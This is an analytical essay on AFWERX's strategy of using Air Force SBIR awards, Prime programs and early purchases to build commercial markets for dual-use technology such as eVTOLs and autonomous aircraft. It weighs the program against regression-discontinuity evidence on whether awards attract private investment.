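# AFWERX's strategy of using Air Force demand to build commercial markets for dual-use technology

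## What AFWERX is and how its strategy is supposed to work

AFWERX is the office that funds startups and other small companies for the US Department of the Air Force, which comprises the Air Force and the Space Force. It looks above all for dual-use technology, which a company can sell to both military and civilian customers. According to AFWERX's *Get Funded* page, the office has awarded more than 9,400 contracts since 2020, worth a total of $7.47 billion. Its leaders have argued that if the Air Force becomes an early customer for a new technology, private investors will follow and a civilian market will grow. In their view, the armed forces can then buy from that market faster and more cheaply than if they had ordered something built only for them.

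### Origins and structure

Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson launched AFWERX on 21 July 2017, during a visit to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Borrowing a model from US Special Operations Command, the Air Force planned to open a storefront near the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, where students, small firms and entrepreneurs could present ideas and get small amounts of money with little bureaucracy. "We know there are people out there with answers to problems," Wilson said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force opens doors to universities, small businesses and entrepreneurs* (2017). The announcement did not mention private investors or civilian markets.

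In 2018, a group called AFVentures began awarding small-business contracts to commercial technology firms. In 2020, the Air Force moved AFWERX into the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and merged it with AFVentures, Agility Prime (a program for electric aircraft), the laboratory's small-business office and some early Space Force work. AFWERX's *2.0 Program Overview* (2022) describes four main parts of the merged office. AFVentures awards the contracts, Spark connects airmen who have ideas with companies, Prime tries to speed up whole emerging industries, and SpaceWERX serves the Space Force. The director worked inside the laboratory but reported to the service acquisition executive, the civilian in charge of what the Air Force buys. In April 2026, AFRL consolidated eleven organizations into seven and placed AFWERX in a new Technology Transition Office. AFWERX keeps its name and structure,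 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL Restructures amid Pentagon’s Innovation Reform Effort*.

### The problem its leaders described

The strategy's most energetic advocate was Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief until January 2021. Speaking to the Defense Writers Group (2019), a forum for reporters who cover the Pentagon, he said his biggest concern was finding a business model that would enlarge the defense industry. He said the Air Force kept returning to the same few contractors because new firms need time to mature a technology, and a program with an urgent need and a strict deadline has to pick a company that is ready. "The worst time to buy something is when you need it," he said. His remedy was to pay several companies early, before there was a deadline.

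Meanwhile, private capital had come to account for over 80 percent of US spending on research and development, according to Jason Rathje, then director of AFVentures, in its *FY18–FY20 Impact Report*. Fifty years earlier, the best technology had come from inside the government, most of it funded by the Defense Department, and the Pentagon's buying procedures were still based on that arrangement.

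The companies doing the new work tended to avoid the Pentagon, and Roper did not blame them. He said the government was "too slow" and attached so many conditions that working with it could make a startup fail in a competitive market. Money that Congress had set aside for small companies had not solved this. In Breaking Defense's 2019 article *You Have To Be Willing To Bleed A Little Bit*, he complained that "SBIR mills", often offshoots of large contractors, had captured some of it. To move faster, the Air Force held Pitch Days, where founders presented to officials and could leave with a contract. The first, in New York in March 2019, produced 51 contracts worth $8.75 million.

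Rathje and Roper made somewhat different cases. Rathje wrote that commercial innovation moves quickly "without the need for government funding or influence". On that view, the Air Force mostly needs a way to find and adapt existing technology. Col. Nathan Diller, who directed AFWERX until December 2022, argued similarly in his opening letter to the 2022 overview that dual-use technology is frequently faster and cheaper to buy because innovators already have products under way, often with substantial private funding. Roper wanted military demand to help create companies and markets. He was thinking of China, where he believed the state picks technology firms and gives them cash early, and he wanted American startups to have some of that early help without the state choosing the winners.

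A strategy of access succeeds if the military gets useful products, whoever paid for them. Building markets also requires additionality, meaning that some of the private investment would not have arrived without the award.

### SBIR and the Open Topic

AFWERX does nearly all of this through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, which Congress created in 1982. It requires federal agencies with large research budgets to set aside a share for small companies. The Air Force's share is 3.3 percent, according to AFWERX's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026). A sister program created in 1992, STTR, requires companies to have a research partner such as a university. Below, "SBIR" refers to both programs.

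SBIR has three phases. Phase I pays for a feasibility study and Phase II for a prototype. Phase III is any later work or purchase that grows out of the first two phases and is paid for with non-SBIR money, from either a military office or a private source. Companies cannot apply for Phase III, but an earlier SBIR award legally allows a contracting officer who wants the product to buy it directly, without holding a new competition.

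Usually, a government office describes a problem and small companies compete to solve it. This is called a Conventional topic, or a "Specific Topic" at AFWERX. The buyer is known from the start, and the product often has no civilian use. In June 2018 AFWERX began running Open Topics, in which companies propose any technology they think the Air Force could use. Evaluators judge each proposal on technical merit, defense need and commercial potential.

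An Open Topic company may begin without a customer, so it spends much of Phase I finding one. To enter Phase II, it needs a Customer Memorandum signed by both a "customer", the organization that would manage and fund a later purchase, and an "end-user", the organization that would use the product. The signatories may work in the same place and need no particular rank. The memorandum does not commit anyone to buy. According to AFWERX's *General FAQs* (2023), its lawyers reviewed the template at length to make sure it was not binding.

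The National Academies' *DOD's SBIR/STTR Processes* (2026) observes that a Conventional topic starts from a need that some office has already identified, whereas an open proposal may match no existing need and so have no natural buyer. Open Topics nonetheless largely replaced Conventional ones in the Air Force, and in 2022 Congress told every agency with an SBIR program to hold at least one open competition a year. AFWERX began to narrow its Open Topics in 2026.

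### The awards, and two companies that received them

Between a Phase II prototype and a large purchase lies the gap that people in defense call the "valley of death". AFWERX has two bridging awards for it, the Strategic Funding Increase (STRATFI) and the smaller Tactical Funding Increase (TACFI). Both add SBIR money to a Phase II project on condition that others pay too. A third, the Strategic Breakthrough award, is new in 2026. AFWERX currently lists these terms:

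| Stage | SBIR money | Matching money | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | up to $323,000 | none | 6 months |
| Phase II | up to $2.1 million | none | 24 months |
| TACFI | $375,000 to $2 million | one dollar per SBIR dollar | 24 months |
| STRATFI | $3 million to $15 million | $6 million to $45 million | 48 months |
| Strategic Breakthrough | up to $30 million | one dollar per SBIR dollar | 48 months |
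| Phase III | none | the buyer or investor pays everything | no fixed limit listed |

The range for STRATFI is wide because companies can match the SBIR money in two ways, according to the 2023 FAQs. For each SBIR dollar, a company must bring either two dollars of other government money, or one government dollar and two private ones. The smallest award needs at least $6 million in matching funds, and the largest needs $45 million under the second option. Either way, a military or other government office must contribute money from outside SBIR. TACFI has no such condition, so a private investor can supply the entire match. For the Strategic Breakthrough award, at least a fifth of the match must come from the Pentagon's program budgets.

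Announced totals can combine SBIR money with matching funds. Laurent's *Supersonic Contracting* describes a $60 million STRATFI contract for Hermeus, a developer of very fast aircraft. That figure equals the maximum award plus the maximum match, so the SBIR part was probably much smaller.

Lumena, a company that went through most of the stages, makes MindGym, a mirrored booth where airmen practice staying calm under stress using light, sound and guided exercises. It began with a $50,000 Phase I award under the Open Topic, less than a sixth of today's ceiling. A $1.5 million Phase II award followed in 2020 and a $1.8 million TACFI award in 2024. Between 2022 and 2025 the company also received 21 Phase III contracts worth about $2.75 million in total. Air Force Global Strike Command, the largest of the buyers named on AFWERX's *About Us* page, spent about $572,000 in 2024. The program counts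 this as a successful transition, meaning the technology moved from SBIR funding to a military buyer's own budget, although the $3.35 million in SBIR funding exceeded the total value of the Phase III contracts.

Ditto, whose software lets devices share data when the network fails, took the larger route. After a Phase II award in 2023, it received a $12.7 million STRATFI award in 2025 and in October 2026 announced a $17 million contract to supply the platform across US Special Operations Command. That money came through a Pentagon program for fielding new technology quickly. AFWERX chose both companies as success stories, so their examples show how the stages connect but can't be used to judge how often companies get through them.

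### The chain and what each link assumes

In the first link, a company uses a small award to find a military user. AFVentures described its Phase I contracts as "many small bets", each of which would test an idea and identify a possible Air Force customer. This assumes that such a customer exists, that a few months are enough to find one, and that whoever signs the memorandum can commit funds. The last assumption looks weakest to me if the signatory is an enthusiastic squadron with no purchasing budget.

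 A unit can want a product badly and still depend on another office to pay for it.

That user's interest then reassures investors. Roper told the Defense Writers Group that investors look for anything that raises the odds of an early customer, and that the military had previously been off limits as one. The founder of Vita, which makes a device to stop loads from spinning beneath helicopters, told AFVentures that the company's first Phase I contract convinced angel investors and that it raised over $1 million within 20 days. This is one founder's account in AFVentures' own report. An award is useful information to an investor only if the companies that the Air Force selects tend to win purchases later. Roper told Laurent in 2022 that if the new firms never reached recurring revenue, investors would write off the federal government as a "cul de sac". An Air Force award would then do less to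 help the next group of startups attract investors.

Next, private investors pay for most of the development. In the first STRATFI competition, companies asked the Air Force for $300 million and offered more than $1.1 billion in private investment alongside it. Roper hoped that the chance to triple or quadruple their money would persuade program offices, the units that manage Air Force purchases, to contribute. But the matching offers do not show whether the investors would have invested anyway. This step also depends on investors paying for work the military needs, when they may expect most of their return from civilian customers.

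Civilian sales are then supposed to bring the price down. Roper reasoned that the military pays higher prices than commercial buyers and needs smaller quantities, so it can support a company through the expensive early period until its costs fall. This helps the Air Force later only if a civilian market appears before the company runs out of money and civilians want nearly the same product. Roper's remarks on satellites show how civilian and military needs can differ. A commercial operator has no business reason to protect a satellite against laser attack, while the military may have to. He thought the Air Force could stay close to commercial designs for communications satellites, but expected the laser threat to be a greater worry for imaging satellites.

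In the final step, the military buys at scale, using budgets that AFWERX does not control. "There's no phase three account," Roper said in 2019; the money has to come from the program offices. A company that wants lasting sales usually needs a place in a program of record, an acquisition program with its own planned line of funding. This step therefore depends on some program having both a need and free money when the product is ready. As a safeguard, Roper made internal customers put in their own funds before a large award. He took a refusal as a sign that they were unlikely to buy.

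### Venture backing and the law

Although AFWERX's strategy relies heavily on investors, the law limits how far it can favor companies that already have them. Under the SBIR statute, an agency may not use investment by venture capital firms, private equity firms or hedge funds as a criterion for an award. However, AFWERX accepts funding commitments tied to the proposed work as evidence of commercial potential, which is one of its three criteria. These can be a letter of commitment from a private source or a commitment from a government office in the Customer Memorandum.

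In practice, a company can get credit for an investor's letter promising to fund the particular project, but not for simply having a well-known investor. The distinction is small, and startups with venture backing will often find such a letter easier to get. Other companies can still meet the STRATFI matching requirement, since the rules allow the whole match to come from government money.

### Three meanings of "first customer"

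Roper called the military an "early customer", and AFRL's *AFWERX* page describes the office as "becoming an early adopter to de-risk emerging markets". Phrases like these can mean three different things.

The Air Force pays for research through Phase I and Phase II awards. These are contracts rather than grants, with payments tied to deliverables and milestones, and the Air Force takes no shares in the company. It receives a study or a prototype, so an investor would be wrong to treat a Phase II award as a sale.

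Along with contracts for testing and early use, the Prime programs offer young companies help they could not easily buy: test sites, government experts and early military reviews of whether an aircraft is safe to fly. This help may be worth more than the cash to a company that cannot sell its product until a regulator approves it.

The Air Force can also buy finished products to use, from a budget meant for that purpose. Only these purchases complete the strategy, by giving a company the recurring revenue that Roper thought investors would look for.

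AFWERX has changed how it describes its goals. In its *AFVentures Open Topic Overview* (2022), the mission included "incentivizing private, for-profit investment in national security interests", and success meant that companies both met Air Force needs and built strong non-defense markets. By late 2026, the mission of AFWERX as a whole was "Rapidly delivering commercial technology to the warfighter." A later version of the Prime page also dropped the term "early adopter". The page now refers to "reducing risk and accelerating the development of emerging markets", which AFWERX can do without buying anything.

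## Prime programs: electric aircraft, then autonomy and AI

Agility Prime was the first Prime program and the one in which the Air Force tried most openly to build a civilian market. It opened in spring 2020 to companies developing eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. Most of these companies want to sell or run them as air taxis. Roper called the program "a template" for using the full military market to support a young commercial one, as Warwick reported in *USAF Agility Prime Aims To Boost Investor Confidence In EVTOL Market* (2020). He hoped that, if it worked, the Pentagon would approach all commercial technology the same way.

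### The small-drone precedent

Roper based his argument on the history of small drones. He said the Pentagon had failed to engage American drone makers while the industry was young, and the supply chain had moved abroad. By 2020 the Chinese company DJI led the market, and its drones had become a security concern in the United States. "Because we were not proactive," Roper said, the market had developed in a way that helped neither national security nor American industry. He feared the same would happen with eVTOLs, especially because the pandemic was drying up private capital. At the program's launch event, startups were discouraged from taking "adversarial capital" from countries like China.

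The drone story is good evidence of the harm done by losing a market, but weaker evidence that early Air Force orders can prevent that loss. Nobody knows how much the Pentagon would have had to buy to keep drone production in the country.

The budget raised a similar doubt about eVTOLs. Congress gave Agility Prime $25 million for fiscal 2020, about 3 percent of what it would cost to certify one aircraft, according to estimates Mark Moore of Uber Elevate, the ride-hailing company's air-taxi division, gave at the launch event. He estimated that an experimental aircraft cost $100 million to $150 million to develop and another $750 million to $1 billion to certify.

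Roper expected private money to fill the gap. He told Warwick that working with the Defense Department now raised a company's value to investors, when it used to lower it. He said private investors were putting in three dollars for each government dollar, up from 75 cents before the Air Force changed how it treated startups.

### How the program reduces risk

AFWERX sorts the obstacles facing a new industry into technical, regulatory and financial risks, and offers help with each. Lt. Col. Tom Meagher, then head of the Prime division, described this approach in a briefing titled *AFWERX Prime*.

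AFWERX uses joint testing to address technical risk, the chance that an aircraft will not do what its maker promises. Beta Technologies of Vermont took its electric ALIA airplane to three military exercises in 2024. In January, a rescue helicopter brought a simulated casualty to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and an ALIA of the version that needs a runway flew the patient on to a nearby airfield. In February the ALIA made 16 flights in five days for the Vermont Air National Guard, and in June it carried 500 pounds of cargo per flight, according to AFWERX's *FY2024 Annual Report*. Beta gained flying hours under realistic conditions, and the Air Force learned which jobs suited the aircraft.

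Regulatory risk is the chance that approval comes late or not at all. Before an air taxi can carry paying passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design with a type certificate. The Air Force cannot issue one, but it runs a separate airworthiness review for aircraft that fly for the military. Joby Aviation, a California eVTOL maker, received the program's first military airworthiness approval in 2020 (Albon, *Joby, L3Harris developing autonomous aircraft for defense missions*, 2025). Planners hoped the review, and data from the flights it allowed, would help the FAA decide faster.

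Contracts for testing and early use address financial risk. In July 2023 AFWERX gave Archer Aviation, another California company, two contracts worth up to $142 million over five years, according to AFWERX's *2023 Annual Report*. They allow up to 24 months of flights on military bases, and Archer still owns the aircraft. Joby's contract was worth up to $131 million and covered up to nine aircraft for the Air Force and other agencies. AFWERX mentions only "multiple contracts" with Beta since December 2019.

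All of these sums are ceilings, and a company receives the full amount only if the government keeps ordering work. Joby put the potential value of all its defense contracts at $163 million in ASDNews' *Joby Widens USAF Partnership, Will Deliver 2 eVTOL Aircraft* (2024). That total goes back to 2016, when the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Joby early money and access to test ranges. Joby had a military backer four years before Agility Prime opened, so it is hard to credit the program with the company's start.

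The Space Force copied the scheme in 2022 with Orbital Prime, a program for companies that want to refuel, repair or remove satellites in orbit. By the end of 2023, the program had awarded 175 contracts worth $121 million.

### Carrying the template to autonomy

In April 2023 Andrew Hunter, who then held Roper's old post as acquisition chief, approved a Prime program for aircraft that fly themselves. Lt. Col. Bryan Ralston, who ran it, said in Clouse's *AFWERX launches new Prime program* (2024) that his team surveyed emerging markets after Agility Prime and chose autonomy because the industry had matured over the previous five to ten years and many parts of the Air Force needed the technology.

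AFWERX added in its 2023 report that much useful autonomy technology already existed outside the traditional defense industry, while the Air Force lacked the people and experience to develop and test enough of its own. This is closer to Rathje's argument about access than to Roper's about creating markets. AFWERX still wanted to speed up the commercial market for autonomy, but it also set out a path to military use from the start. Companies would compete in demonstrations for funding and later purchases "which could allow them to transition into Air Force programs of record", in the words of AFWERX's *Fly-Off #1 Opportunity Open for Submissions*. When Agility Prime began, by contrast, its leaders were still looking for military missions.

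The program's main contribution is letting developers fly unproven software in restricted airspace at Duke Field, near Eglin. A system called APEX checks each command the software sends to the aircraft and blocks any that would break a safety limit. Developers can then fix a bug and fly again within hours, because the new version doesn't need another round of test approval. The first outside developer, Near Earth Autonomy of Pittsburgh, arrived in October 2023 to test automatic landing and obstacle detection on a large drone.

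Among the other partners, Anduril supplied its small Ghost drones, and RapidFlight won a $10 million, 36-month contract to design and build customized drones quickly. In its first open competition, the program sought new ways to navigate small drones, for instance by camera, magnetic field or the position of the sun and stars.

Cargo flying was the work with the clearest civilian use. In August 2024 Joby and Reliable Robotics flew 47 autonomous missions in California during an Air Force exercise, delivering aircraft parts and other supplies over more than 6,600 miles. Joby's system came from Xwing, a startup it had bought that year, which had flown in an earlier round of the exercise. Both companies put their technology into the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo airplane already in wide civilian use, so they can sell autonomy without first certifying a new kind of aircraft.

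By 2026 Autonomy Prime's stated purpose had moved toward the military. In the 2023 report, the goal was to accelerate "the commercial market for autonomous/automated capabilities". AFWERX's *Autonomy Prime* page now describes maturing technology and handing it to acquisition offices and combatant commands. Its projects include drone swarms and a "long-range kill web", a network that links distant sensors to weapons. New SBIR awards stopped on 1 October 2025, when SBIR's legal authority lapsed, and AFWERX reopened competitions only in April 2026, according to Clouse (2026), in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*. Autonomy Prime continued after the gap. In mid-2026 AFWERX's *Prime Overview* no longer included Agility Prime, but it listed Autonomy Prime beside Agile Support Prime, for autonomous logistics and advanced aircraft, and a program for weapons-industry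 capacity under the heading "affordable mass".

### Spending on AI and unmanned systems

Autonomy Prime accounts for only part of AFWERX's spending on autonomy and AI. The office's 2023 report lists $76 million for artificial intelligence and machine learning across 109 companies, and $220 million for unmanned systems and vehicles across 231. The report gives no years for these figures, but they probably cover only fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023). The six technical areas it lists total $968 million, which fits within AFWERX's $1.2 billion budget for that year and is far below the more than $4 billion the office had committed since 2019.

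On that reading, AI companies received about $700,000 each on average and unmanned-systems companies about $950,000. The split is rough because a drone that steers itself could fit either category.

Some of the AI work doesn't involve flying. HTX Labs has received about $16.9 million since 2019 for virtual training, which now includes a conversational assistant that guides mechanics through engine maintenance. Darkhive of San Antonio is closer to Autonomy Prime's aims. AFWERX gave it a $5 million Phase III contract in 2023 to run its autonomy software on several kinds of drone. In 2026 the Pentagon awarded it $49.7 million, the largest award in the history of the rapid-fielding program that also paid for Ditto's software, according to AFWERX's *News & Success Stories*. Darkhive's customers are defense and public-safety agencies, so its growth is little evidence of a wider civilian market.

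### What happened to the air-taxi market

Under Agility Prime, the Air Force planned to field a small number of eVTOLs by 2023, and Roper's goal was to operate 30 by 2030. Joby delivered an aircraft to Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2023, and Beta brought its ALIA to Duke Field a month later. AFWERX met the 2023 target only in the sense that it had aircraft to test.

The civilian market has taken much longer to develop than its promoters expected. Uber Elevate planned to start air-taxi service in 2023. Joby, which bought the division in 2021, aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and then 2026. According to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), at the start of December 2026 no eVTOL had an FAA type certificate and no company had sold an air-taxi ticket.

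Still, the aircraft are flying under an FAA pilot program that began with an executive order in June 2025 and lets manufacturers fly real missions before certification. In July 2026, two of Beta's airplanes relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. Both were the version that takes off from a runway, which Beta is certifying ahead of its eVTOL. Three manufacturers are testing autonomous flight in the FAA program, and two of them, Joby and Reliable Robotics, had flown cargo for Autonomy Prime in 2024. This is the best sign so far that a Prime program's military trials and civilian development can support each other.

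By 2024, AFWERX had awarded more than 60 Agility Prime contracts worth over $390 million, and it wrote that the program's efforts had "contributed to" more than $14 billion of private investment in the industry. That is about $36 of private money for each dollar of contracts. But the $14 billion includes money from investors who may never have considered the Air Force, and AFWERX does not estimate how much would have been invested anyway.

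Measuring Prime's effect would require comparing its companies with similar firms outside the program, or winners with applicants who narrowly missed. AFWERX's 2023 and 2024 reports give totals and success stories for Prime but no such comparison. The economist Sabrina Howell and colleagues have made one for Open Topic awards, but it doesn't measure the value of Prime's test ranges and airworthiness reviews. A control group for Prime would be hard to find because Joby, Archer and Beta all took part.

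A defender of Agility Prime could reply that Roper's first concern was to keep the industry in the country. AFWERX makes a similar argument when it points to several mature American-built aircraft that a military program could now buy quickly. The program looks better by that measure than by certification dates, though it is no easier to tell what would have happened without it.

### The turn toward military aircraft

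All three companies are now developing military or autonomous aircraft alongside their civilian ones. In November 2025, Joby Aviation flew a version of its air taxi that has an added gas turbine and software that can fly it without a pilot. Joby is developing the aircraft with the defense contractor L3Harris and expects to sell it to civilian and military customers. Archer has announced two hybrid aircraft, one military and one civil, and is working with Anduril, according to Aviation Week's *Archer Launches Twin Military, Civil Hybrid VTOL Programs*. Beta is building the MV250, an uncrewed military cargo aircraft.

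The Air Force is paying for some of this work. In July 2025 its research laboratory gave Joby a Phase III contract worth up to $17 million to develop its autonomy software, according to contract records on HigherGov (2025). By November 2026 the Air Force had committed almost $37 million to this line of work and capped testing at $50 million, according to Comoglio's *Air Force Expands Joby Autonomy Contracts After Cross-Country Tour* (2026).

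In Aviation Week's *Beta CEO*, BETA Technologies' chief executive, Kyle Clark, called the MV250 a "smart tactical move" that speeds up civil certification through military testing and autonomy technology. This is plausible because BETA is building the aircraft from airframes and systems it has flown for years. Joby also expects to use what it learns from defense exercises in its air taxi. Military work can also bring in some money and keep a company's engineers flying while it waits for the FAA.

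Less hopefully, the same facts could also mean that military work is replacing the civilian market. Clark told Reuters that Beta had brought the MV250's first flight forward by six months and was spending more on military programs. In the interview, carried by GDN Online as *Beta Technologies speeds up development of military cargo drone, wins FAA grants*, he said political "tailwinds" were "compelling us to invest further in defence". Work on a military drone takes engineers' time away from an air taxi unless the two aircraft share most of their parts.

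Military and commercial needs may come to overlap less. Joby's electric air taxi flies about 100 miles on a charge, which is enough to cross a city. Beta says its MV250 can fly 1,300 nautical miles when moving between bases, or carry a 2,000-pound payload over shorter distances. After the 2024 tests, AFWERX shifted its attention from battery-powered eVTOLs to hybrids, which suit military logistics better. If the services want range and cargo while cities want short, quiet passenger flights, military orders will do less to lower the price of an air taxi.

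The funding so far supports Clark's reading, or at least counts against the other one. Joby's $37 million in autonomy work is less than a twentieth of Moore's lowest estimate of the cost of certifying a single aircraft, and Beta raised $1 billion from its public offering. Private investors are still paying for most of this industry, and most of them presumably expect civilian sales. Large military production orders could change that. If Beta starts producing the MV250 in quantity while its civilian eVTOL is still uncertified, the military aircraft will be much harder to describe as a bridge.

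### Anduril and the drone wingmen

Anduril, which makes drones and military software, followed a more direct route. It won an Open Topic award in 2019 and later supplied Ghost drones to Autonomy Prime. In 2024 the Air Force chose it to build a prototype for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a program for uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Its aircraft, the FQ-44, first flew in October 2025. In June 2026 Anduril and General Atomics won production contracts four months ahead of schedule, as Ryan reported in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (2026). The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 of the uncrewed jets by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

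Anduril also won part of the software work. The Air Force is buying the jets' autonomy software separately from the aircraft, and requires every supplier to follow a government-owned standard so that it can move software between aircraft. It put six companies in a pool of software suppliers and gave three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, early production money, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Anduril and Shield AI are young companies backed by venture capital, and the other four are established contractors. The Air Force intends to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

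Anduril entered through AFWERX's most open competition and reached a major program of record within seven years, beating older firms on the way. Roper had wanted to add this kind of company to the defense industry. It is much less clear that Anduril needed AFWERX to succeed. It won the jet contract in a separate competition with its own budget, and its wealthy private backers might have been enough without a small award in 2019.

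Anduril also did not need a civilian market. Nobody outside the armed forces will buy its FQ-44. Its investors backed a company that was always going to sell mainly to government defense customers, whereas Joby's and Archer's investors have been waiting for a passenger market.

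## Do awards bring in new firms and private capital?

AFVentures reported that companies in its portfolio had raised $2.22 billion from private investors after winning Open Topic awards. Like the $14 billion that AFWERX associates with Agility Prime, this total cannot show how much private capital the awards brought in, because it includes money the companies would have raised anyway. The Open Topic offers better evidence because the Air Force kept the scores of the companies it turned down. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) uses those scores to estimate the effect of an award.

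### Who came in

The Open Topic reached companies that were new to government. According to *Small Business Research Programs* (2022), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, about 43 percent of the 1,001 companies with Open Topic awards had no earlier federal contract, compared with 14 percent of the 771 with Conventional awards. These figures exclude 208 companies that won both kinds of award and averaged more than 20 earlier contracts. Including them would probably narrow the gap a little.

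Speed may have been part of the Open Topics' appeal. In fiscal 2019 and 2020, the Air Force took an average of 35 days after applications closed to issue an Open Topic Phase I contract, compared with 172 days for a Conventional one. One company told GAO that it could take part immediately instead of waiting for a Conventional topic that suited its product.

In Howell and colleagues' sample, 20 percent of Open Topic applicants were in the San Francisco Bay Area, Boston or New York, where venture capital is plentiful, compared with 12 percent of Conventional applicants. GAO found that women owned 9.6 percent of Open Topic winners and 12.6 percent of Conventional winners.

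Many of the new companies did not advance past Phase I. Air Force officials told GAO that only about a fifth of Open Topic Phase I winners went on to Phase II. One company met dozens of enthusiastic Air Force contacts, but none gave it the memorandum it needed to apply. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) reports that across the Defense Department, conventional Phase I awards were more likely than open ones to lead to Phase II.

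### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

A company that impresses Air Force evaluators may impress investors too, so winners could raise more money than losers even if the awards did nothing. To address this, Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which focuses on applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. Three evaluators independently score each Phase I proposal, and the Air Force funds proposals in order of total score until the money for that competition runs out. Companies on either side of the cutoff are likely to be similar, so if they then fare differently, the award is the most likely cause.

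The main sample consists of 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,056 entered one of six Open Topic competitions and 1,227 entered one of 328 Conventional ones. The data on these firms run until January 2023, at least 37 months after the last awards. The analysis includes every applicant but gives more weight to those near the cutoff. Limiting it to the two ranks on either side of the cutoff, which left 811 firms, produced similar results.

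The method is valid only if officials could not push a favored company over the cutoff. They probably could not, since no evaluator controls the total score and applicants did not bunch just above the cutoff. In the Open Topic, companies that narrowly won also did not differ significantly from those that narrowly lost in age, size, earlier patents or earlier contracts.

### What an award changed

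| Outcome after applying | Share of all 2,283 firms | Effect of an Open Topic award | Effect of a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investment | 9.2% | +12 points | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| Non-SBIR defense contract above $50,000 | 16.6% | +11.4 points | −8.6 points (not significant) |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 points | −8.7 points (weak evidence) |
| More than one later SBIR award | 3.1% | −0.7 points | +9.3 points (weak evidence) |

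Among companies near the Open Topic cutoff, winning increased the chance of raising venture capital by about 12 percentage points. That is a large effect, since the paper's results table shows that only 9.2 percent of firms in the whole sample raised any. The paper's text puts the effect at 178 percent of the average, but the table's figure makes it about 130 percent. The effect on defense contracts was 69 percent of the average, and the effect on patents was 79 percent.

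The direction of these effects is much more certain than their size. The Open Topic's advantage over Conventional topics in venture investment could plausibly be from about 1 to 24 points. In the 2021 draft, which used a different sample and a shorter follow-up, the effect of an Open Topic award on venture investment was only 5.2 points.

GAO used that draft to estimate that about 10.9 percent of companies that narrowly won Open Topic awards later raised venture capital, compared with 5.7 percent of those that narrowly lost. These figures imply that roughly half of the winners that found investors would have found them anyway. The final estimate implies that a smaller share would have. Neither estimate shows how much of the $2.22 billion would not have been raised without the awards, because a few companies with very large rounds could account for most of it.

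A Conventional award had no positive effect on investment, contracts or patents. It seemed to raise a company's chance of winning more SBIR awards to about four times the sample average. The researchers call this "lock-in", and it resembles the problem of SBIR mills that Roper complained about. They found a similar pattern in Conventional competitions from before 2017, so the weak results were not simply due to the Open Topic drawing good projects away.

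### Why so small an award might matter

An Open Topic Phase I award was worth about $50,000, a third as much as a Conventional one. Howell and colleagues think it works as Roper expected, by showing investors that a military customer is interested. They also argue that an Open Topic reveals uses for a technology that the military had not thought of, which gives the company a reason to invest more in it. In line with this, the Open Topic's advantage in later defense contracts was larger among firms outside aerospace and defense, at 16.4 points compared with 9.4 across all firms and years. However, they knew the industry of only about half the firms.

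Investors may also have backed Phase I winners partly because they expected more SBIR money to follow. A Phase II award averages about $830,000, and founders give up no shares to get it. About half of all Phase II applicants win one, and every applicant that had raised venture capital in the year after Phase I won one. Investment made for this reason would still count as additional, but it would be little evidence that investors had come to see the military as a good long-term customer. The study does not record investors' reasons for investing.

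Matching money could also explain part of the effect, because AFWERX offered to match outside funding in Phase II from the second Open Topic competition onward. In an appendix, Howell and colleagues excluded investment that the Air Force had matched. Most of the effect remained, at 4 points compared with the older estimate of 5.2 points.

A separate test of competitions that offered no matching gave an estimate of 7.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that winning "significantly increases" venture investment even without matching, which is a stronger claim than this test supports.

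### Do different applicants explain the gap?

These results come from comparing winners with losers within each program. They do not show that rewriting a Conventional topic as an open one would have the same effect, because the Open Topic attracted more of the companies that venture capitalists like to fund.

Howell and colleagues tested this in several ways. Adjusting for each firm's age, size and technology changed the results little. When they compared Conventional topics with one another, winners of the less specific topics did better on patents than winners of the narrow ones, but not detectably better on venture capital. They also examined 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional topic before trying the Open Topic. Among these firms, an Open Topic award raised the probability of a later defense contract by 15 percentage points. It raised the probability of venture investment by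 less than 6 points, which could be due to chance. Howell and colleagues accept that venture investment seems to depend more on who applies.

The Open Topic's advantage over Conventional topics also varied with firm age. For venture investment, it was 22 points among the younger half of the sample and close to zero among the older half. For defense contracts, it was larger and clearer among the older firms. These estimates are imprecise, but they raise the possibility that capital and contracts went largely to different companies, while AFWERX's strategy depends on the same company getting both.

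### The objections of small defense research firms

The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC), which represents small companies in the SBIR program, called AFVentures' investment total "fairly meaningless, and misleading" because nobody could say how much of it the awards had caused. The Air Force had asked SBTC to comment on the 2021 draft and on AFVentures' impact report. SBTC has a stake in this argument because it defends firms that win many SBIR awards. It wanted the Air Force to reverse a planned split of SBIR money that gave 80 percent to Open Topics and STRATFI and 20 percent to Conventional topics.

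SBTC thought the draft study had a similar flaw. Companies that already have venture investors usually plan further rounds, so they will raise more money whether or not the Air Force picks them. If they are also more likely to win, the study would overstate the award's effect on private investment. SBTC suspected that such companies made up most of the Open Topic's winners. It complained that the study neither excluded them nor controlled for earlier backing, though either would have been easy.

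The comparison at the cutoff largely answers this, because the narrow losers also include venture-backed companies. Near the Open Topic cutoff, 9.5 percent of winners and 6.7 percent of losers already had venture backing, a difference that could be due to chance. The final version also adds the control that SBTC asked for and several others, and the effect on venture investment falls only from 12 percentage points to about 10. Only 9.7 percent of all Open Topic applicants had venture backing.

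SBTC's explanation could still hold for applicants who scored far above the cutoff, because investors may already have been courting them. Howell and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect among top-scoring winners, but no losers had similar scores to compare them with.

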